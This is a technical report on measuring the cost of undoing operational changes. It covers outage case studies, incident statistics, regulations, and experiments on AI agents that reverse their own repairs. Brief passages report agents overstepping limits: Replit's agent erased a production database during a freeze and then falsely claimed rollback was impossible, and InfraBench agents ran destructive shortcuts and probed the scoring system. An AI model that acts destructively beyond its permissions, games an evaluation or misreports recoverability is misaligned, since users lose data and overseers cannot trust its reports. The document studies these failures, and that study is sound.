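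Here too, the recovery time depends on when you start counting. According to Good Morning America (2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive both said publicly that the restore took 30 minutes once they were in contact. But according to the copy of Crane's post on Readwise, he had publicly alerted the chief executive within 10 minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, he was helping car rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

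The successful recovery misled at least one other customer. In the Railway forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for the same recovery after a database command had erased a company's bookings and financial records. The reply was that the safeguards cover deleted volumes, but this volume was intact and the command had only emptied the database inside it. The customer had to try to reconstruct the data from the database's logs.

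Even a restore that the provider supports can remove other recovery options. According to Railway's guide to its Postgres databases, restoring a backup deletes any backups made after it. Railway keeps the replaced volume, but an operator who restores too old a copy can no longer switch to a newer backup.

Replit's coding agent made the opposite mistake from the one at PocketOS. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing the agent when it erased a live database during a freeze meant to prevent all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin reported that the agent told him a rollback could not restore the database, but that a rollback worked when he tried it.

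The PocketOS agent assumed that its deletion would affect only the staging system, and Replit's agent treated a recoverable loss as permanent. Neither had checked, so an agent's claim that an action can or cannot be undone is weak evidence. Wrongly calling a loss permanent also does harm, since a user who believes it may rebuild by hand what a rollback would restore in minutes.

### Which incidents become public

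These cases don't show how often recovery fails. Companies tend to publish reviews of long, visible outages, and the SEC examined Knight because of the disaster in the market. Successful undos are seldom reported. Atlassian mentions its routine rollbacks of single customers in one sentence and does not count them. Suppose a company has had two failed restores and both became public. The public record would look the same whether 198 other restores had succeeded unreported, for a failure rate of 1%, or only two had, for a rate of 50%.

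Some harmless outcomes become public only by accident. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a Railway user reported that the provider's agent had erased a database that had no backup. According to an automatic reply, the user's screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so Railway had never applied them. If the user had read the screen correctly, there would be no public record of the event. Failures can also go unreported, because a provider that loses one customer's data may settle the matter privately.

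Hindsight is a further problem because reviewers can usually find an untested assumption behind a failure, but case reports do not show how many such assumptions stay harmless in systems that work. On the night of the deletion, for example, GitLab's engineers discovered that someone had set the database's connection limit far too high almost a year earlier. The setting had caused no trouble until they restarted the database.

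The reports differ in how well they support the claim that a drill would have helped. The case is strong for GitLab, since anyone who tried to restore a daily backup would have found the storage empty. A large drill at Atlassian would have shown that restores were slow, but engineers would still have had to build a faster method. Whether a drill would have helped Knight depends on what traffic the testers chose.

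An incident can still disprove an assumption that held through dozens of drills. The table lists the assumed and achieved recovery in date order.

| Incident | Assumed recovery | Achieved recovery | What nobody had tested beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Removing the new software would stop the faulty orders | The fault spread from one server to all eight | The old software with the new marked orders |
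| GitLab, 2017 | Daily backups would limit the loss to about a day | About 6 hours of data lost, about 18 hours to restore | Whether the backups existed, and how fast the staging disks were |
| Atlassian, 2022 | RPO of 1 hour, RTO of 6 hours | Data loss of 5 minutes, outages of 3 to 14 days | Restoring hundreds of sites into databases in use |
| Replit, July 2025 | No rollback possible, according to the agent | The rollback worked | The agent's claim |
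| South Korea, September 2025 | Recovery within 3 hours | About a third of systems back after two weeks, G-Drive lost | Running the systems without the Daejeon site |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Only a three-month-old backup left, according to the founder | Data recovered after more than 30 hours, according to both parties | Recovery from the loss of a whole volume |

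## Incident statistics, surveys and audits of recovery

Individual cases cannot show how long recovery usually takes, so operators study large collections of incidents. Most companies summarise their own incidents by their average duration, called the *mean time to recovery* (MTTR). MTTR is easy to compute but a poor guide to undo cost, because a few very long incidents can account for most of the average.

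### Why a falling mean may show nothing

In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash traces the measure to factories, where the same machine breaks in the same way and takes a predictable time to repair. Software incidents are much less regular. Nash founded the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which holds over 10,000 public incident reports from about 600 organisations. Incident durations are skewed at every company whose data she has plotted, with many short incidents and a long tail of slow ones.

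In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, Davidovič tested how this skew affects the mean. He used real incident durations from three companies, which had 350, 798 and 2,186 incidents according to slides published by USENIX. His simulation repeatedly drew two random samples from one company's incidents, shortened every incident in one sample by 10% to represent the effect of a useful tool, and compared the means. The comparison often failed to show the improvement, and often showed one when neither sample had been shortened. Nash repeated the experiment with VOID data and got the same result, except that the results for one company with thousands of incidents came closer to the true 10%.

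The size of the problem can be calculated for one of Davidovič's companies. Half of its incidents ended within 67 minutes, but 5% lasted longer than 528. *Measuring Incident Duration*, an independent re-analysis, approximates these figures with a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. The fitted curve has a median of 70 minutes and a mean of 153, and only about 27% of incidents last longer than the mean. With the fitted spread of $\sigma = 1.25$, the standard deviation divided by the mean is

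$$\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2}-1} \approx 1.94.$$

The company had 103 incidents in 2019. The mean duration of 100 such incidents has a standard error of about 19%, and the ratio of two yearly means has a standard error of about 27%. If nothing changes between years, there is a roughly 35% chance that the mean falls by a tenth or more. If a new tool shortens every incident by 10%, there is about the same chance that the mean rises.

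Better statistical methods help only a little. *Measuring Incident Duration* compares geometric means, which are less sensitive to long incidents than arithmetic means, and counts how often a standard significance test detects the change in duration.

| Incidents in each group | Real reduction in duration | Share of simulations that detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
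| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data from before the change and 40 from after it to collect 4,000 incidents in each group. It can therefore use its own incidents to confirm that a new rollback tool halved recovery times, but not that the tool made them slightly shorter.

Even these figures assume lognormal durations. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), written by a self-described non-statistician, takes the view that durations follow a power law and that trends in the mean then contain no useful information. In a power law, the chance that an incident lasts longer than $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the standard error above no longer applies. If it is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. The 2022 VOID report found durations that looked lognormal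 at some organisations but not at others. *Measuring Incident Duration* suggests that the exceptions may come from mixing different kinds of incident. Undo times mix rollbacks with much slower restores, so it makes sense to record the two separately.

### What to report instead

Suppose that the example company reverses ten changes in each of two quarters. These are the invented times in minutes:

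- First quarter: 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9, 12, 45, 600
- Second quarter: 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 60, 165

In the first quarter, only the last rollback failed, and the operators had to restore from backup. In the second quarter, the last two rollbacks failed.

| Summary | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Median | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Ninth of the ten times | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |
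| Failed rollbacks | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The mean undo time fell by more than half, although the typical undo became slower and twice as many rollbacks failed. The improvement comes entirely from one restore that took 165 minutes instead of 600. Excluding the failed rollbacks doesn't correct this misleading improvement, because the mean for the successful ones also falls, from about 11 minutes to about 9.

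The median, a high percentile and the share of failures describe these quarters better, but ten undos are too few to show that the procedure itself got worse, because one extra failure could easily be chance. Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile did not reliably detect a 10% improvement either. With 100 lognormal incidents a year, as above, the median would fall by at least 10% about 32% of the time with no real change, almost as often as the mean.

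The mean is still needed to estimate the total harm from many undos, because the median barely reflects the rare disasters that account for most of it. The operators can estimate the mean more reliably from its parts, as in the earlier calculation that gave about 450 tenant-hours with monthly tests, than from a year of incident records. Those records might contain no broken rollback, and their mean would then be close to 42 tenant-hours.

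De Vesine and Luck, of the monitoring company Datadog, warn that judging teams by mean recovery times and raw incident counts creates perverse incentives. For example, a team can lower its mean by declaring more trivial incidents that end in two minutes.

### What an incident's duration includes

Nash calls duration data fuzzy at both ends, and a Gmail incident on 27 April 2022 shows how much the choice of start and end can matter. The incident report is one of 950 from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian that *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses to test whether language models can diagnose incidents. A configuration change delayed email worldwide for 65 minutes, from 21:30 UTC until engineers finished rolling it back at 22:35. Google posted its first public notice at 22:32 and announced that the problem was over at 22:58, so someone who had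 only the notices would record 26 minutes. Neither figure is the time the rollback took, because the report does not give its start time.

Durations also depend on how urgently people worked. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that low-severity incidents in Microsoft's AI services stayed open much longer than serious ones, because engineers had little reason to hurry. A model trained on such records to estimate undo times might rate harmless changes as the hardest to reverse.

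### How often engineers roll back

Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents*, studied how Microsoft's engineers ended serious incidents in Teams, its chat and meeting service. Satarin (2023), in slides of the same title, gives the study's figures for 152 incidents. Chen and colleagues later used similar categories for the AI services.

| What ended the incident | Teams, May 2021 to May 2022 | AI services, June 2020 to February 2024 |
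|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Infrastructure change, such as adding machines or a failover | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Fix by an outside party | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Improvised fix | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Code fix | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Recovery without intervention | 7.9% | 19.7% |

Rollback was the most common remedy in Teams. Based on 152 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its share is about 16% to 30%. Chen and colleagues do not report how many incidents they classified, so readers cannot calculate an interval for the AI services.

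Rollback is more common among incidents that a recent change could have caused. In Teams, rollback ended 47% of the incidents caused by configuration bugs, while a corrected configuration ended 21%. The 22.4% figure also includes the many incidents, such as disk failures, that have no change to roll back.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that fixing code or configuration by hand took significantly longer than rolling back. This supports rollback over fixing forward, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Engineers can roll back when they suspect a particular recent change, and those incidents may be easier to end by any method. When the cause is obscure or the data have changed, they may have to write a fix because a rollback would not work.

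The shares also depend on how researchers sort the incidents. Chen and colleagues took a comparison group from Microsoft's other cloud services and classed 54.7% of its remedies as improvised, against 11.8% in Teams. The services may differ that much, but one team of researchers may also call something an improvised fix that another would call an infrastructure change. The Teams study left out about 35% of incidents because their reports were incomplete. If engineers write shorter reports after a quick and uneventful rollback, the true share of rollbacks is higher than 22.4%.

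None of this gives the probability that a rollback works. The categories record what ended each incident, so a rollback that failed before an engineer wrote a code fix would presumably count as a code fix. To estimate the failure rate, a company would have to log every rollback attempt. Outsiders could start with the public collection by Tran and colleagues, in which 832 reports describe the remedy. But the collection excludes reports that gave neither a cause nor a remedy, and the companies had already chosen which incidents to publish.

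In about 30% of incidents in the Teams study, engineers knew the cause but lost time to poor documentation, missing procedures or manual deployment steps. Detection also varies between services. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services, so an undo cost measured on a well-monitored service may be too low for a new one.

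### What a survey of software teams adds

The best-known figures on failed changes come from Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme, which surveys people who build and run software. An EU law discussed below is also abbreviated DORA. The programme asks what percentage of changes degrade the service and then need a remedy (the *change failure rate*), and how long the service generally takes to recover from such a change. It sorted the 2024 survey's participants, about 3,000 people, into four groups.

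| Group | Share of respondents | Change failure rate | Recovery from a failed deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | 5% | Less than an hour |
| High | 22% | 20% | Less than a day |
| Medium | 35% | 10% | Less than a day |
| Low | 25% | 40% | A week to a month |

The "high" group has twice the failure rate of the "medium" group because the programme grouped teams by several measures, including how often they deploy. A low failure rate and fast recovery do not always go together, so a company needs to measure both.

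Survey respondents choose a range from memory, and few are likely to know their median recovery time. *Measuring Incident Duration* argues that recovery times are still useful for comparing many organisations, because the large sample averages out much of the noise that makes one company's trend unreadable. A large sample does not remove a bias that respondents share, for instance if most of them remember the smooth recoveries.

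The question's wording is a bigger limitation for measuring undo cost. It counts rollbacks, hotfixes and fixes forward alike as remedies, so the reported recovery times don't measure rollback alone. The ranges are also very wide. If a failed change cut off the 500 tenants in one cell, "less than a day" could mean 600 tenant-hours or nearly 12,000.

### What the rules require

US federal agencies must follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53). Under control CP-4, an agency must test its contingency plan, review the results and correct what went wrong. The agency chooses how often to test and what kind of test to use, so a tabletop exercise can count. For systems whose failure would do the most damage, agencies must also restore selected functions from a sample of backups. The catalogue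 includes a full recovery of the system to a known state only as an optional addition.

An auditor checking CP-4 examines the plan and test records, interviews staff, and decides whether the agency has satisfied the control. A pass means that the agency tested its plan and followed up on the results. An agency can pass even if its recovery was slow, and pass results alone would contain no recovery times to analyse.

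The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function and periodically test their backup and restoration procedures. All but the smallest firms must also test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year and after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions. These tests must include scenarios involving cyberattacks and switchovers to backup facilities. When a firm restores data after an incident, it must check the data's integrity.

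Payment systems, clearing houses and similar institutions face a stricter expectation. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2012), written by international committees of central banks and securities regulators, call for regularly tested plans that let critical systems resume within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day. Two hours is a design target, however, and in their 2016 guidance on cyberattacks the committees told operators to use judgement when resuming, so that they don't make matters worse. A clearing house that reopened on time with corrupted records could pass them on to every bank connected to it.

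None of these rules requires an organisation to time the reversal of a routine change. A separate NIST control has agencies keep earlier configurations to support rollback, and the EU's detailed rules on change management call for fallback procedures in case a change fails. A firm can meet both requirements with a stored file and a written procedure. The switchover tests under the EU act come closer to measuring reversal, since the firm normally has to move its work back afterwards. But the firm could record only the time of the initial switch, and the return can take much longer, as it did for Facebook's web traffic.

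## Experiments on AI agents that reverse their own actions

Incident records don't show how often rollbacks work, but researchers can measure this by testing AI operations agents on artificial systems. They can break a system on purpose, let an agent act, check whether its undo worked and start again from an identical copy. In most experiments, though, they measure whether the agent repaired the original fault, and they assume or simulate much of the undo.

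### Undo and retry in STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of four AI agents that repairs cloud services without human help. One agent detects failures, one diagnoses them, one carries out repairs and one undoes repairs that fail. The services run on Kubernetes, widely used software that stores a description of which programs should be running and continually adjusts the machines to match.

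Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of the affected component on a stack. To reverse a failed repair, the undo agent works through the stack from newest to oldest and has Kubernetes return each component to its saved state. STRATUS rejects commands it cannot undo, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

A rule called *Transactional No-Regression* decides when to undo. STRATUS measures the severity of a failure as

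$$\mu = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service guarantees, $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ are positive. The repair agent may run up to 20 commands as one transaction. If the severity afterwards is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the whole transaction.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity between transactions never exceeds its starting level, because a repair that stands has not raised severity and an undone repair returns the system to its earlier state. The proof assumes that undo restores that state exactly, which an experiment on undo would need to test. They acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on the outside world.

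The guarantee also doesn't cover harm during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a faulty program version, and severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The proof compares only the severity before the transaction and after the undo, so it leaves out the rise to 30 that customers would have experienced. If the faulty version cut off the 500 tenants in one cell for 10 minutes, it would cause 83 tenant-hours of outage even with a perfect undo.

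Severity does not include lost data either. A repair that erased every order and silenced the alerts would lower the severity, so STRATUS would not undo it. STRATUS therefore has to recognise and reject a command like the PocketOS deletion before it runs. STRATUS lets only one of its own agents make changes at a time, but this lock does not stop engineers or other programs. If one of them changes a component during a transaction, returning the component to its saved state could erase that change, as in Waghmare and Sufi's test with two writers.

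Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into small cloud applications. They also tested a version without the undo agent, in which each new attempt started from the state the last one had left. In a third version, the agent had only one attempt. All three versions used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
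|---|---|---|
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

On AIOpsLab, undo tripled the number of problems STRATUS solved. The best competing agent solved 6 of the 13 problems. STRATUS retried at least once in over 80% of the problems and at least five times in over 30%, so it used its undo agent regularly. Undo also cut the average time per problem from 20 minutes to 14.

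The advantage is only six problems, and the results are sensitive to small choices. The success rate fell from 69% to 51% when the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, was raised from 0 to 0.2. But removing undo lowered it to 23%, a larger fall than any temperature setting caused. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model would probably find the right repair sooner and need undo less often.

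On ITBench, removing undo made no difference. In 8 of the 18 problems, restarting the failed components cleared the fault, so the agent could succeed without riskier changes. About 44% of its changes were errors that it easily noticed and fixed on the next attempt, such as naming a program version that does not exist. Success on ITBench also depends mainly on whether the alerts stop, so a run can count as a success even if a failed attempt left harmful settings behind. Undo may have removed some of these settings without improving the score.

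Limiting the size of a transaction makes it easier to undo but makes the agent less capable. With a limit of 3 steps, STRATUS solved none of the AIOpsLab problems, which include detection and diagnosis as well as repair. With 10 steps it solved 54%, and performance levelled off after 15.

These experiments measure how much undo helps an agent make repairs. The scores count solved problems, so they do not measure how closely the restored state matched the saved one. STRATUS assumes that the undo itself is accurate.

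### GuardedAct's reversibility score

STRATUS tries a repair and reverses it if the system gets worse. GuardedAct, from *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, estimates harm and reversibility before acting. A language model proposes actions of five types, such as restarting a service or restoring an earlier version of its configuration. A simplified copy of the backend replays the last five minutes of monitoring data, applies each action and follows its effects for 60 simulated seconds.

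The simulation gives each action $a$ a blast radius,

$$B(a) = \sum_s w(s)\,p(s \mid a).$$

The sum covers every service $s$ within three steps of the target in the dependency map. The weight $w(s)$ is the service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the fraction of the simulated time for which the action degrades it. A service counts as degraded if its 99th-percentile latency rises by more than 50% or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. Unlike a count of tenants, this blast radius partly accounts for duration, but it leaves out lost data and anything that happens after the first minute.

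GuardedAct then calculates a *rollback confidence*, the score that must reach 0.6 for an action to go ahead without review:

$$RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,\bigl(1 - r(a)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is a reversibility score for the type of action, and $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the candidates for the current incident. The researchers set $r$ for the five types from 30 recovery records they labelled by hand, an average of six per type.

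The trouble with this formula is that $B_{\max}$ depends on what else the model happens to propose. If a restart is the only candidate, its blast radius equals $B_{\max}$ and its score is simply $r$, or 0.10, so a human must review it. If the model also proposes an action with 2.5 times the blast radius, the same restart scores

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.64$$

and passes. Nothing about the restart has changed.

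An action passes a threshold $\theta$ if its share of $B_{\max}$ is at most $(1-\theta)/(1-r)$. A threshold of 0.6 gives the following limits.

| Action | $r$ | Passes if its blast radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any size |
| Rate limiting (accepting fewer requests) | 0.45 | 73% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of $B_{\max}$ |
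| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of $B_{\max}$ |

The gate compares candidates only with each other, so their scores would stay the same if all of them became 100 times as harmful. One very harmful candidate makes every milder one more likely to pass. If the simulation predicts no harm from any candidate, the formula divides zero by zero.

A configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90, so the gate never blocks one, no matter how many services it would degrade. Knight Capital's removal of its new software was a similar action, and it spread the fault to seven more servers.

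Dividing by a fixed maximum, such as the blast radius of a total outage, would stop the other candidates from affecting the score. GuardedAct already has a fixed scale, because it labels each blast radius low, medium or high by comparison with 50 past incidents, but the published rule for the gate does not use these labels. Configuration rollbacks would still need a separate limit on blast radius, because their high $r$ outweighs any harm the simulation predicts.

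An irreversible action can still have a low undo cost, such as restarting a program that keeps nothing important in memory. GuardedAct gives restarts its lowest value of $r$, presumably because nobody can recover what the program held in memory. But restarts were harmless in the ITBench problems because Kubernetes automatically replaced the stopped components.

### The GuardedAct trials

The researchers tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network with 30 running components. They injected five faults, including a memory leak and a wrong setting, 100 times each. They compared GuardedAct with a language model that acts directly, a fixed set of rules, and a model that chooses from the same five action types without the simulation or the gate.

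| Result | Direct model | Fixed rules | Five action types only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollbacks after a failed health check | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a human | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |

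The rollback rates were measured on the test system, whereas the blast radii are simulated and the reversibility scores are human judgements. The gap between 90% and 55% may overstate the improvement in undo, because the two systems were probably not reversing the same actions. GuardedAct's gate favours actions that are easy to reverse, so its rollbacks would succeed more often even if it were no better at carrying them out. The paper instead attributes the higher rate to the simulation, which it says checks in advance that a rollback is feasible. As described, however, the simulation applies the action but doesn't reverse it.

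The paper does not give the number of rollbacks behind each percentage. If every trial that failed to recover involved one rollback, GuardedAct's 90% would come from 63 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 96%.

It is also unclear how the researchers counted the 35% of actions that went to a human. If each trial involved one action, GuardedAct acted alone in 65% of trials, so at least 22 of the 87 percentage points of recovery came from trials in which a human had to decide. Either someone reviewed and approved those actions within five minutes, or the researchers assumed that someone would.

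The recovery times appear to exclude review time. Subtracting the simulation's average of 8.2 seconds from GuardedAct's mean leaves 53.2 seconds, close to the 52.6 seconds for the version without the simulation or the gate. If 35% of trials had included a two-minute review, the mean would have been about 103 seconds. An operator comparing GuardedAct with a fully automatic system needs a mean that includes review time, because tenants are waiting during the review.

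When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions sent to a human rose from 5% to 80%. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70, where a human reviews 28% to 50% of actions.

These figures fit poorly with the paper's other results. The harm rate is below 4% throughout the recommended range, yet the main results, at a threshold of 0.6, show 5.2% of healthy services degraded. The paper does not explain how the two measures differ. In another test, removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. But at a threshold of 0.3 the gate stops only 5% of actions and recovery is highest, so removing the gate should change little. The trade-off between harm and human labour is plausible, but these numbers are a weak basis for choosing a threshold.

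GuardedAct also assumes that the diagnosis identifies the right service. The paper acknowledges that an action that looks safe in the simulation can go ahead even if it targets the wrong service. The mistaken failover in the running example is an error of this kind. The simulation might correctly predict that moving a healthy cell causes little disruption in the first minute, but the move becomes harder to reverse as customers write orders to the standby.

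### Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

An agent that is interrupted or makes a mistake may have to return to an earlier point. Many agent programs therefore save *checkpoints*, copies of the agent's progress, its files or the whole machine it runs on. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five such programs recover. The researchers gave each program 347 tasks involving files, databases and terminal commands, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per task and had the agent repeat the work after it. In all 1,735 runs, they actually performed the undo and checked the result.

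| What went wrong after the restore | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took a different path when it repeated the work | 1,174 | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint lacked something the agent needed | 1,166 | 67.2% |
| Restored parts came from different moments | 489 | 28.2% |
| Something outside the agent had changed since the checkpoint | 198 | 11.4% |
| An outside effect remained, but the agent had lost its record of it | 40 | 2.3% |

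A run can appear in several rows. The researchers counted only differences that could affect the task's outcome, but a different path can still lead to a correct result. The percentages therefore measure hazards, and the share of tasks that would fail is probably lower. An AI system identified the problems, and a manual check found that 98.7% of its findings were correct.

The causes depend on what the program saves. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's progress but not its files, and something was missing in about 90% of their runs. Hermes and Cline save the files but can restore the files and the agent's conversation to different moments, which caused mismatches in about 70% of their runs. E2B saves all the files and memory of a virtual machine. None of its 347 runs had missing or mismatched parts, but the agent still took a different path in half of those runs.

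Checkpoints do not cover effects on the outside world, but these caused few failures in the main experiment because most of the tasks stayed on one machine. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the agent's record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterwards, recovery failed in 90 of the 96 workflows, typically because the restored agent repeated the action. When the agent recorded the action first, recovery failed in 93, typically because the restored agent skipped an action it had never taken.

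The researchers chose the worst moment for the interruption, so these figures do not estimate how often such failures happen. They do show that changing the order of the two steps does not solve the problem. A better solution is for the outside service to detect and ignore repeated requests. Without such a check, an agent restored to a point before it sent payment reminders could send them all again.

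Reversing agents' actions seems to be common in practice. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. Because that figure is a share of respondents, it doesn't show what share of actions needed reversing or what share of reversals worked.

### How rarely research and benchmarks cover undo

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, classified 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 27, or 6%, include any form of rollback, the fewest for any of the ten operations in the survey. The survey covers a selection of works centred on agents' memory, so the 6% does not apply to all research on agents or to products in use.

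Only some of the 27 works address the hardest kind of undo, which is reversing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. Others cover reverting a stored fact or compensating for a half-finished task. Ding and colleagues describe the reversal of outside effects as "rarer still". They also observe that AppWorld and τ-bench, two benchmarks for agents that use software tools, check whether an action was correct but not whether a wrong action could be undone.

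*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, comes closer to scoring how well agents undo their own actions. It tested 18 combinations of AI model and agent software on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a crashed machine, with three attempts at each. The agents had full administrator rights. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again and 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted (for example, through a restart), but only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The checks come from different tasks, so these rates do not follow the same repairs through successive stages.

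Cleanup resembles undo because the agent must find and remove what it or the incident left behind. All 18 combinations left something behind. But an agent can remove every temporary file and still be unable to return the system to its earlier state. A planned expansion to between 40 and 60 tasks includes a check on rollback.

Gao and colleagues also had an AI model search the logs for dangerous commands. It flagged 27 of 16,511, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the scoring system. That is fewer than 2 in 1,000 commands, but an average of one for every 24 of the 648 scheduled attempts. A flag means that a command looked risky in context, not that its effects were found to be irreversible.

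*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, finds that the evidence for practices such as reversible agent actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than live services. One exception is *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) by Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group. It describes agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. The agents save a device's configuration before changing it and restore it automatically if later checks fail. The paper reports that they resolve over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help.

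Malik reports that automatic rollbacks followed "a small percentage of execution attempts" and that all of them recovered within the time limits. The paper gives neither the number of rollbacks nor the limits. As with clean drills, a perfect record over 300 rollbacks would be much stronger evidence than one over three. A perfect record in restoring network settings would also be weak evidence about restoring databases, where customers may have written new records since the change.

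## Setting autonomy thresholds from measured undo cost

An autonomy threshold should balance how long approval keeps tenants waiting for a remedy against what it takes to undo a wrong action. GuardedAct's gate uses a threshold of 0.6 for every incident, but the right value depends on how many tenants are waiting, how long a reviewer takes and how reliably operators can reverse the action.

### When acting alone costs less than asking

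Suppose an agent proposes a remedy that is right with probability $p$. Asking for approval delays the remedy by $d$ hours, the outage costs $c$ an hour, and a wrong action costs $U$ to undo. Assume for now that reviewers catch every error. The table shows what each choice adds to the cost of the outage.

| Choice | Remedy is right | Remedy is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0 | $U$ |
| Ask first | $cd$ | 0 |

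On average, acting alone adds $(1-p)U$ and asking adds $pcd$. The agent should therefore act alone when

$$p > \frac{U}{U + cd}.$$

The delay prolongs the outage only if the remedy is right. The rule assumes that undoing a wrong remedy does not slow the search for the right one, which is optimistic if the same engineers do both.

$U$ and $cd$ must also be in the same unit. Operators who want to count labour or lost data as well can convert everything to money. If they can't put a figure on an effect, the formula gives no threshold and a human should decide.

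### What drills do to the threshold

In the example service, 400 tenants are down and approval takes 15 minutes, so $cd$ is 100 tenant-hours. The agent proposes to fail over the cell it has identified as broken. If it has picked the wrong cell, the failover disrupts another 500 tenants. With the operators' assumed 5-minute undo, $U$ is 41.7 tenant-hours and the threshold is $41.7/141.7$, or 0.29. The agent could therefore act without approval even when it is more likely to be wrong than right, provided its probability of being right is above 0.29.

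That figure assumes that the undo always works. If it fails with probability $q$, the expected cost is

$$U = (1-q)\,U_{\text{works}} + q\,U_{\text{fails}},$$

where $U_{\text{fails}}$ is the 16,500 tenant-hours for restoring a whole cell from backup. For $q$, a cautious operator can use the 95% upper limit from the drill record, which is 9.5% after 30 clean drills and 1% after 300.

| Evidence about the undo | $U$ in tenant-hours | Threshold |
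|---|---|---|
| Assumed 5 minutes, never fails | 42 | 0.29 |
| Drilled 40 minutes, never fails | 333 | 0.77 |
| 5 minutes, 30 clean drills | 1,606 | 0.94 |
| 5 minutes, 300 clean drills | 205 | 0.67 |
| 40 minutes, 300 clean drills | 494 | 0.83 |
| No drills | 16,500 | 0.99 |

After 30 clean drills, the possibility of a failed undo accounts for 98% of $U$, so a faster rollback script would hardly change the threshold. A failure rate of 0.25% adds as much to $U$ as the 5-minute undo, and it would take about 1,200 clean drills to rule out a higher rate. After 300 clean drills, undo time has a larger effect, and increasing it from 5 to 40 minutes raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83.

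The upper limit on $q$ is deliberately pessimistic, but the rule compares average costs, so an operator could use an average estimate of $q$ instead. If every failure rate was equally likely before the drills, the average after $n$ clean drills is $1/(n+2)$. With a 5-minute undo, the threshold is then 0.85 after 30 drills and 0.49 after 300. The choice between the two estimates depends on how much the company fears a rare disaster.

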